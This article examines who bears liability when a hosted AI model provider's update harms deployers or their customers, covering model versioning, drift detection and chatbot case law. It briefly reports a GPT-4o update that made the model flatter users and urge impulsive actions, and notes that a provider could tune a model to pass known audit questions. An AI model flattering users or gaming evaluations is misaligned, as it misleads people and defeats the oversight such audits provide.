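# Who Is Liable When a Model Provider's Update Harms a Deployer or Its Customers

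## The parties, the update and the possible claims

Many businesses now use artificial intelligence models that another company trains and hosts. A bank might use one to sort complaints, and a travel agency might use one to answer questions about refunds. The host can change the model at any time, and a change that improves it for most users can still harm a product that one of them has built on it. Liability for model updates concerns who bears the resulting loss. Most decided cases on changes of this kind involve older software or consumer subscriptions, so lawyers often have to argue by analogy when a language model's behavior suddenly changes.

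### The chain from provider to customer

The provider is the company that trains or hosts the model and controls when it changes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the business that builds the hosted model into its own product or decisions. The customer is the person or firm that uses the deployer's product or is affected by it. Sometimes a reseller stands between the provider and the deployer. The reseller is usually a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers several providers' models through one account.

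The underlying documents use other words for the same parties. In the May 2025 version of its business contract, OpenAI calls the deployer "Customer" and the deployer's own customers "End Users". The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for a firm that uses an AI system, whether or not that firm built anything.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why responsibility is hard to place along such a chain. The provider knows the model's limits and the failures found so far, but not what each deployer will do with it. The deployer is often smaller and less technical than the provider, yet it adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs. The user of the finished product knows best what depends on its answers, but may not know about faults the provider has already found. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on one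 party makes that party responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulators, who can spread duties among several firms. But a court hearing a claim for money must decide whether a particular defendant has to pay a particular claimant, however many other parties were involved in the product.

A deployer that gets a model through a reseller may not know at first which company it has a contract with. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, the answer varies by model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells its Claude models there, and a deployer that uses them agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models and adds the license that comes with each one. The deployer may not pay the seller directly. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a deployer that reaches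 Claude through Amazon or Google pays the cloud company. It also accepts that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platform, and that changes to the platform may materially affect its use of the model. If that deployer's product goes wrong, it has to find out which company's part of the service changed before it knows which contract to read.

### What the provider can change

A hosted model runs on the provider's or the reseller's machines. The deployer's software sends each request over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The request contains the text to answer and the name of the model that should answer it. A business that downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware decides when to change it, but the deployer of a hosted model controls only the name in its requests. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, contrasts hosted models with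 ordinary software, where a library (a package of ready-made code) fixed at one version today will work the same way years from now. Providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release.

An upstream update is any change by the provider that alters what a deployer's unchanged requests return. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls an update silent when the provider makes it without telling the public and it materially affects what users see.

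A deployer's exposure depends partly on whether it uses an alias or a pinned version of a model's name. An alias is a general name that the provider redirects to newer models over time, while a pinned version is a dated or fixed name that is meant to keep returning the same model. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o, for instance, gpt-4o was the alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 a pinned version. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the newest model available in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved it three times between August and November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes a similar auto-updated alias for Gemini models, which always points to the latest stable version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalog of bad habits in software built on language models, lists using a bare alias as one of them and recommends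 always specifying the fixed name.

That advice is hard to follow because model names don't reliably show whether a version is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a pinned version, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. Deployers also can't always look up which version an alias currently refers to. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, two publish a central list matching aliases to dated versions.

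Pinning also protects against only part of the risk. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the answers behind a name can change. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model itself. Google did this on October 8, 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings it uses to serve it. Anthropic did this on July 1, 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A provider that pins a name promises to keep the same model but remains free to change how it serves that model, so the model's behavior can change even when its weights do not (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026).

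A redirect usually has a date and an entry on a web page, so in a dispute the deployer can show what happened and the provider can argue that it gave warning. A change in how the provider serves the model often leaves no such record, and the deployer may know only that the answers got worse.

### Contract, tort and privity

Someone who has suffered a loss needs a legal ground for making another person pay for it. One ground is contract, under which a party that breaks its promise owes the other party compensation, even if the only harm is lost money. Another is tort, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes duties whether or not anyone has made an agreement. For example, a driver owes care to a pedestrian the driver has never met, and a manufacturer can be liable to a stranger injured by its defective product. Statutes, such as consumer protection laws, add to both.

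A contract generally binds, and gives rights to, only the parties who made it. Lawyers call the relationship between those parties privity. A traveler who books through an agency has privity with the agency, and the agency has privity with its model provider. The traveler usually has no contract with the provider, because they accepted the agency's terms and paid the agency, and they may never learn whose model wrote the answer. A traveler who has their own ChatGPT account does have a contract with OpenAI, but for a different service.

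There is an exception for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders whom the contracting parties meant to benefit and who may therefore enforce the contract. Providers exclude such rights in their contracts. OpenAI's agreement with deployers defines "End User" to include anyone who uses a deployer's application, makes the deployer responsible for what those people do under its account, and states that there are "no intended third-party beneficiaries". The agency is therefore responsible for what its travelers do under its account, but the travelers have no rights under the agreement. Anthropic's commercial terms require the deployer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements in the model's answers without checking them, so a traveler sees that warning only if the agency passes it on.

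These clauses determine who may sue under the contract, but they do not by themselves remove a tort duty the provider owes to someone who never signed it.

### An invented example

This case and its figures are invented. A travel agency pays a provider $120,000 a year for a hosted model and uses it to build an assistant that tells customers whether they can get a refund. In 0.5% of conversations the assistant promises a refund that the agency's rules do not allow, and the agency accepts this error rate. The provider then makes an unannounced change. The rate of wrong promises rises to 4%, although the agency has not changed its software or its instructions to the model. The agency takes ten days to notice the increase, and in that time the assistant handles 60,000 conversations.

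| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Wrong promises in 60,000 conversations at the old rate of 0.5% | 300 |
| Wrong promises in 60,000 conversations at the new rate of 4% | 2,400 |
| Extra wrong promises after the change | 2,100 |
| Cost of the extra promises at $300 each | $630,000 |
| Investigation and legal work | $70,000 |
| Total loss | $700,000 |

The sum leaves out the 300 wrong promises that cost the agency $90,000 over the same ten days, because the assistant would have made them even without the provider's change.

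Who first bears the $630,000 loss depends on whether the agency honors the promises. If it does, it takes the whole loss and has one substantial commercial claim, most obviously against the provider. If it refuses, 2,100 travelers each lose $300. Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount, so many of the travelers will never bring a claim.

Suppose instead that a health company builds an assistant on the same hosted model to tell people how much of a medicine to take. After the unannounced change, the assistant gives a wrong dose, and someone takes it and suffers lasting injury. That person could be a child whose parent asked the question, and have no contract with either company. Courts have long been more willing to compensate bodily injury than lost money in claims outside contract, so the same update can leave the provider in a quite different legal position.

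### Who can claim against whom

The traveler's claim against the agency comes first because the agency is the only company the traveler has dealt with. The claim may be in contract, based on the agency's terms and the promise made through the assistant, or in tort, for carelessly supplying false information. The provider's change to the model explains the error but is not obviously a defense, because the agency chose to answer its customers through a system that another company could alter.

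The agency will then want its money back from the provider. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid an injured person to recover some or all of the payment from another responsible party. The agency's recourse depends heavily on a contract that the provider drafted. Facchini compared the terms of five providers and one hosting company in October 2026. None promised a stable model, and all reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Contracts like OpenAI's also generally limit damages to the previous twelve months' fees, and the agency's $700,000 loss is nearly six times what it pays in a year.

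A customer can also sue the provider directly. Without a contract with the provider, the customer must rely on tort or on product liability law, which holds manufacturers liable for defective products. A traveler who lost $300 is unlikely to succeed, because US law generally leaves purely financial loss from a failed bargain to contract. The person who took the wrong dose has a much stronger reason to sue the provider, especially if the health company is small and cannot pay.

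The parties may also claim on their insurance. The agency may have a policy that covers what it owes to others, or one that covers its own losses when a supplier's technology fails, and the two cover different parts of the $700,000. The injured patient's health insurer may pay for treatment and then seek reimbursement from someone else. An insurer that has paid can usually take over its policyholder's claim, but with any existing limits or weaknesses. If the agency agreed to limit what the provider owes, the same limit will ordinarily apply to the agency's insurer.

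## How hosted models change, and how a deployer can prove it

To recover any of its $700,000 from the provider, the travel agency has to show that the provider changed the model and that the change led to the extra wrong promises. If the provider has not announced the change, the agency can rely only on its own records and whatever the provider is willing to hand over.

### Changes that providers acknowledged

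In the spring of 2025, Google offered developers a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On May 6, Kilpatrick (2025), a product manager at Google, announced a newer version in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and added that the March name now pointed to it. Developers who had taken the date in the name to mean a fixed model complained in a long thread on Google's forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One reported that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. The developer who started the thread conceded that Google's documentation allowed it to change preview models without notice, but argued that across the industry a date in a model's name signals a fixed version. Google later redirected the May version too, according to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

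A deployer harmed by this redirect could easily prove that it happened. Kilpatrick's post gives the date and the replacement, and each response from the model included a field naming the version that produced it. One paying user in the same thread still spent hours looking for a fault in their own code, although the field named the May model all along.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model worse in a way the company's own tests missed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout to ChatGPT finished on April 25. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery.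 The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. It began a full rollback on April 28, which took about a day.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its account concerns ChatGPT, not the API that deployers use. Still, it would give a deployer in a dispute a useful example of what a provider may know before a release.

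xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, has also blamed an update for a failure. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. These instructions, known as a system prompt, are text that the operator adds to every conversation. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Pinning a version does not protect against a change of this kind.

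### Changes that nobody announced

Those incidents came to light because many people noticed them at once. Chauvin and colleagues looked for less noticeable changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company), asked for one token back and recorded the logarithms.

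The numbers vary a little even when nothing has changed, because other customers' traffic and differences between machines affect the calculation. The researchers therefore compared the averages of neighboring 24-hour periods. They flagged a change only if the gap was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the usual gap for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The other three affected closed models, including xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. None of OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed a change. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so these counts don't show that closed models change less often.

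When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Facchini measured whether models' decisions changed, which is closer to a business loss than a shift in the probability of one token, which may make no difference to a refund assistant. Models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, so any difference in the money offered came from those details. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, a year later, and again in October 2026 with more pitches, making 248,400 calls in total.

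By the second run, three of the four original models were no longer available. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 for the study, had withdrawn it from its shared service on May 14, 2026. Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411 on May 31, and Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash the next day. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its original name.

Facchini sent the model identical text both times, but its decisions had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, and in 2026 €12,966 more. An advantage for founders with French names over white American ones had disappeared. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 200. A further run five weeks after the second gave almost the same university result, which suggests that the model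 does not usually change this much in a short time.

A provider's expert would raise the evidence's weak points in court. None of the nine effects changed significantly on its own under the study's strictest test. Facchini's software did not save the returned model name in 2025, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far. The answers also cannot show whether OpenAI altered how it served the same model or replaced the model behind the name.

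### Notice, pinning and retirement

Facchini's comparison of six companies' terms also covered their public documentation as of October 29, 2026. The table gives the stated notice for generally available models (those past the preview stage) and what happened to one model from each provider or host in the study.

| Provider or host | Stated notice before retirement | What happened in the study |
|---|---|---|
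| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14: 3 months' notice, shutdown due January 14, 2027 |
| Google | None stated | gemini-2.0-flash: about 3.5 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | claude-fable-5-1: still available, no retirement before September 1, 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date found |

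In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice, OpenAI's and Mistral's, the provider gave half the notice it had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for shortening it in this case. Preview models get less notice, about two weeks at OpenAI and Google. Together AI gives three days' notice before it redirects a model name.

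Four of the six companies offer pinned versions. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned name will stay the same, but its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, request routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model. Mistral warns that users of an alias may see changes without notice. The providers can edit the documentation that contains these statements, and contract law determines whether any of the statements are binding. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. One person classified all the passages with help from a language model.

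A notice period gives the deployer time to run the old and new models side by side. Once the old model is gone, the deployer can compare the new model's answers only with those it saved from the old one. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for as long as the company exists, but that does not give deployers access to them.

### Recording which model answered

The simplest evidence is a log of every request, in which the deployer saves the time, the full text sent, the settings, the model name requested, the model name returned and the answer. In the Gemini case, such a log would have shown the hour when the May model began answering requests for the March one.

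The returned model name can prove a redirect, but not a change in how the provider serves the same model. In Facchini's study, the advantage that claude-fable-5-1 gave to founders from elite universities grew by about a quarter in five weeks while the returned name stayed the same. Facchini ran each comparison only once and could not say whether this was a real change or ordinary variation.

OpenAI has offered a finer marker, a code called system_fingerprint that is meant to identify the setup behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested its stability in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* by sending 69,600 requests with the same text and settings to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never appeared in more than 19% of the answers. Dated versions varied too, and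 gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 alone returned 163 codes. A deployer who finds a new code on the day its losses began has therefore proved very little. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

### Testing the deployer's own task

A log shows which model answered, but not whether the answers got worse. To detect that, the deployer needs a fixed set of questions with known right answers, which it runs on a schedule starting before anything goes wrong.

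Suppose the travel agency in the invented example asks its assistant 100 refund questions every morning, and the assistant gets them wrong at the same rate as in real conversations. At the old error rate of 0.5%, the agency will see one wrong answer every two days on average. If it sets an alarm for four or more wrong answers in a morning, it will get a false alarm about once in 600 mornings. At the new rate of 4%, the alarm will go off on 57% of mornings, so the agency will probably learn of the change within two days instead of ten. With 1,000 questions, it would expect 5 wrong answers before the change and 40 after it, and would almost certainly notice on the first morning.

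Each day of delay costs the agency about $63,000 in extra promises. Courts generally do not compensate losses the claimant could reasonably have avoided, so the provider could argue that a careful business would have noticed sooner and that the agency should bear the later losses.

The test also has to measure the whole outcome. Facchini compared the DeepSeek model from 2025 with its successor a year later. Among founders who received money, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the new model funded these founders far more often than the old one had, and their lead in the share of founders funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A deployer that tracked only the amounts would have seen an improvement and missed the wider gap. Similarly, a refund test that counts only wrong promises can miss an assistant that has begun refusing valid refunds.

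### Comparing the answers before and after

A model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so one bad answer after an update proves little. The deployer needs many answers from each period and a way to tell a real difference from chance. One common method is a permutation test, which Chauvin and colleagues also use:

1. Measure the gap between the old answers and the new ones, for example in the share that are wrong.
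2. Mix all the answers together and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Measure the gap between the random groups, and repeat the split thousands of times.
4. Count how often a random split gives a gap as large as the real one. If this almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Developers affected by the Gemini redirect made a simpler comparison. According to a later part of the forum thread, they fixed the randomness settings and compared the text, log probabilities and token counts from different endpoints. They concluded that Google was still serving the original March model through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. They could make this comparison only because the old model was still running.

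Other tests need only the text of answers from the provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each API answer with many answers from a copy of the model that the tester runs. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that scores 200 answers by how surprising they would be if the claimed model had written them. The test wrongly flagged honest hosts less than 7% of the time. When a host secretly answered 10% of requests with a different model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

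Both methods require the weights of the claimed model, so a deployer cannot use them on a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The newer test also did badly in a case that looks much like an ordinary update. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, and requests used ordinary user settings, the test never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

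A log-probability test that reads only the first token will miss a change that shortens answers without altering their openings. It also cannot show whether the provider changed the model or the machines running it. Providers sometimes release a change to only some users or regions, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, so another customer's test results may not apply to the deployer's account. They add that a provider that knows the test questions in advance could tune a new version to pass.

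### Whether the loss would have happened anyway

Proving that the model changed is not enough to win compensation. In contract and tort cases, the claimant normally also has to show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have happened without the conduct it complains about. This test is called but-for causation. Courts developed it for ordinary accidents and broken contracts, so applying it to a model update means reasoning by analogy.

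The deployer first has to rule out other explanations. It may have edited its own instructions to the model in the same week, its customers may have started asking different questions because of an airline strike, or the reseller may have changed its platform. Facchini addressed this problem by keeping the text and the experimental design identical. A deployer can address it by keeping a dated record of every change to its own software.

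If the deployer succeeds, the error rates show how much of the loss came from the update. In the invented case, the assistant made 2,400 wrong promises in ten days, and about 300 of them would have happened anyway. A single traveler who received a wrong promise can say there is an 87.5% chance the update caused it, well above the usual standard of proof.

If the error rate had risen only from 0.5% to 0.8%, the assistant would have made 480 wrong promises, 180 of them because of the update. The chance that the update caused any one traveler's wrong promise would then be 37.5%, which is too low to prove causation without other evidence. The agency would be in a better position because it bears the cost of all 480 promises. It could claim for the 180 extra ones without identifying them, if the court accepts statistical proof of the total.

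A general error rate may not show whether the update caused the wrong dose that one patient took. The best evidence would come from running the same question many times on both versions. Suppose the old version gives the wrong dose in 2 of 200 attempts and the new one in 50 of 200. The update would then account for about 48 of every 50 such errors. This test requires the exact question, which the health company must have saved, and a working copy of the old version, which the provider may have retired.

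The parties may also disagree about what would have happened without the provider's conduct. If the agency complains that the provider changed the model at all, the comparison is with the old model still in place. If it complains only that the provider gave no warning, the comparison is with the same change after proper notice, and the agency would have to show that it would have used the notice to test the new version and fix its assistant. That will be hard to prove if the agency had no test set, and the provider can argue that the same promises would have gone out anyway.

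### The provider's records

The provider holds most of the evidence, including the dates of each release, the old weights and the results of its own tests. OpenAI, by its own account of the GPT-4o update, had automated test results, ratings from a trial group and warnings from its expert testers. An outsider could not have obtained any of these by sending requests to the model.

Regulators and researchers face the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and authorities in several jurisdictions took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI had released as a fix.

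In a US lawsuit, each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery is expensive, so it would help the agency with its $700,000 claim far more than a traveler who lost $300. The European Union has its own disclosure duties and presumptions to help claimants who lack evidence. In either place, a deployer that suspects a change should promptly write to the provider and ask it to keep its release logs, its test results and a runnable copy of the old version.

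Some of this argument would be unnecessary if the provider ran the model inside protected hardware that signs every answer, as Ristea and Mavroudis describe. The signature ties the answer to a specific set of weights and settings, and a court's expert could check it without seeing the weights. The provider would have to set this up itself, and the systems needed to manage the signing keys do not yet exist for AI services.

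## When the deployer answers to its own customers

A traveler who sues the agency has to show what the assistant promised and how much money they lost by relying on it. A screenshot and a receipt may be enough. The traveler does not have to prove that any model changed, and the update comes up only if the agency offers it as an excuse.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt took the trip and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications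 after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy correctly.

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that passengers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the discounted fares,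 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The ruling binds no other court, and the airline defended itself poorly. It didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care but heard nothing about how it had built or tested the chatbot, so the decision gives little idea of how much care would have been enough. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Nobody suggested that the chatbot had changed before Moffatt used it.

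### Decisions since Moffatt

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result on a different legal basis. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 the chatbot answered that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had qualified as a specialist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued under Germany's law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct.

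Aesthetify's defense resembled what a deployer would argue after an upstream update. The company said that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had produced the false answers. It also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own accurate texts. The court held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct because the company had enough control over the chatbot, as shown by how easily it had corrected the problem after the association complained. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It awarded no damages to patients because none had sued. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.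 v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final in June.

Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a Munich court, LG München I (2026), held the operator of a search engine directly liable for false statements about businesses in its AI-generated summaries. The court treated the summaries as the operator's own content. But the operator ran the AI itself, so the case does not help divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer.

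DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June. The firm reads the Canadian and Hamm rulings as a sign that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for what the chatbots on their websites tell customers. That reading fits the Hamm ruling better than *Moffatt*, where Rivers did find carelessness, though on thin evidence.

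### "The model changed without our knowledge"

None of these courts had to consider a deployer that could prove its provider had changed the model without warning. Whether such proof would help the deployer depends on the legal basis of the customer's claim.

The update should make no difference to the agency's liability in contract. In common-law countries, a party that breaks a promise is generally liable however careful it was. If the assistant promised a refund and the traveler booked because of it, the promise may be part of the contract, and the agency breaks it by refusing to pay. The agency has better arguments that don't depend on the update. Its terms may provide that only the written refund rules count, or the assistant may have made the promise after the booking, when the traveler gave nothing in return for it.

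Liability under consumer law usually depends on whether a statement was misleading, so a company's good faith may not protect it. Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen its chatbot's false answers. The Hamm court replied that foreseeability matters when a company is liable for a third party's violation, and that the chatbot was not a third party.

Some duties also stay with a regulated firm whichever supplier it uses. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant the specific reasons. If an update changes how a model weighs applications, the lender still has to state the real reasons, although it may not know them. Employers face a similar problem because a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended it. If an employer ranked applicants with a model like the OpenAI one in Facchini's audit, an update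 could add or remove a bias without any change to the employer's own software. In a 2024 ruling quoted in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, a federal judge wrote that an employer cannot "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" hiring to a third party. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has also barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

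Ignorance can matter in negligence, where the court asks what a careful company would have done. Although the agency did not know that the provider would change the model that week, it knew that the provider could, because the provider's terms reserved that right. A court is therefore likely to find that some unannounced change was foreseeable, and to ask what the agency did to prepare for it.

### What care a court might expect

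The Hamm court gave the clearest guidance, though its decision did not strictly need it. The court wrote that Aesthetify would have lost even if the case had depended on whether the company had taken enough care, because patients were obviously likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications, the law sets particularly strict standards in health care, and the company could easily have blocked the false answers before launch. The court left open whether the same would apply if a user had provoked a wrong answer with a leading question.

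A test before launch cannot detect problems introduced by an update six months later. Requiring the deployer to test again after upstream updates would be a small extension of the court's reasoning by analogy. DLA Piper already advises companies to monitor and audit their chatbots as well as test them.

US courts sometimes judge care by comparing costs, a method Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this method, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose daily testing would cost the travel agency $20,000 a year, and each year there is a one-in-five chance of an update as harmful as the one in the invented example. Testing that catches the problem in two days instead of ten prevents about $504,000 in wrong promises. One-fifth of that is about $100,000, five times the cost of testing, so an agency that ran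 no tests would find it hard to argue that it had taken enough care.

The same reasoning suggests that the agency's position gets worse each day. A daily test of 100 questions would have had almost a 99% chance of detecting the problem by the fifth morning, so a traveler who got a wrong promise on the eighth day can argue that a careful agency would have fixed the assistant by then. That argument fails for a traveler who asked an hour after the change, because even a careful agency could not have known about the problem yet.

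The earlier traveler could still argue that the agency should have had a safeguard that worked regardless of the model. Aesthetify made two repairs to its chatbot. It told the model to answer neutrally when a question mentioned specialists, but an update could make a model follow such an instruction less reliably. It also added a filter that removed the German word for a medical specialist from the chatbot's answers, whichever model wrote them. The agency could likewise use ordinary code to compare each promised refund with the customer's booking before sending the message.

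Pinning a version takes little effort, and a court might reasonably ask why a company used an alias when a change of model could change what it promised its customers. But a pinned name does not protect against version drift, so pinning would not be enough to show that the deployer had been careful. Human review makes most sense where errors are dangerous and there are few enough answers to check, as with the health company's dosing answers. The agency's assistant handles 6,000 conversations a day, so its staff could check only the ones that end in a large refund.

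A general warning that AI makes mistakes may do little to protect a deployer. The Hamm court rejected Aesthetify's argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what chatbots tell them. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more because they see machines as less prone to error. A specific warning beside each refund answer might protect the deployer better, but neither that court nor the Canadian tribunal had one to consider.

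### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred deployers from arguing that an AI caused a claimant's harm autonomously. The rule, which AB 316 added as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

AB 316 does not itself make anyone liable, so the claimant still has to prove a breach of contract, a lack of care or some other wrong. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which divides responsibility according to each party's share of the blame. The agency could not defend itself by saying that its assistant decided on its own to promise refunds. It could probably still blame the provider for changing the model, because that blames another company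 and not the AI, but the statute does not mention this case. The statute applies to anyone who developed or modified the AI, so the provider cannot use the autonomy defense either.

Blaming the provider might reduce what the deployer owes without removing it. Suppose the patient who took the wrong dose has $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages. A jury adds $600,000 for pain and suffering and finds the provider 60% at fault and the health company 40%. In California, each defendant who shares fault for a bodily injury is generally liable for all of the financial losses but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. The patient could collect $640,000 from the health company, which is the full $400,000 plus 40% of the $600,000. The health company would then have to recover the provider's share of the financial losses from the provider.

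### Suing the supplier as the deployer's agent

US discrimination law lets some people sue a supplier as well as the business that used its product. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for Northern California. Workday, the supplier, sells hiring software to employers, who are the deployers. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by race, age and disability.

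In July 2024 the court allowed the claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that the court relied on a 1984 appeals decision, under which an agent can be liable in its own right if an employer hands it functions that employers traditionally perform. The applicants alleged that employers had let Workday's software reject candidates. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, discusses the court's contrast between this and spreadsheets or email, which employers use without delegating any responsibility to them.

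The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported the applicants and proposed a similar test, under which a vendor is an agent if the employer has given it "significant authority" to act on its behalf. The agency later deleted the guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

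In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go forward. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). An applicant could therefore sue the supplier without first winning against the employer.

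No court has decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her on November 10 to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that employers made the decisions. It also says the applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

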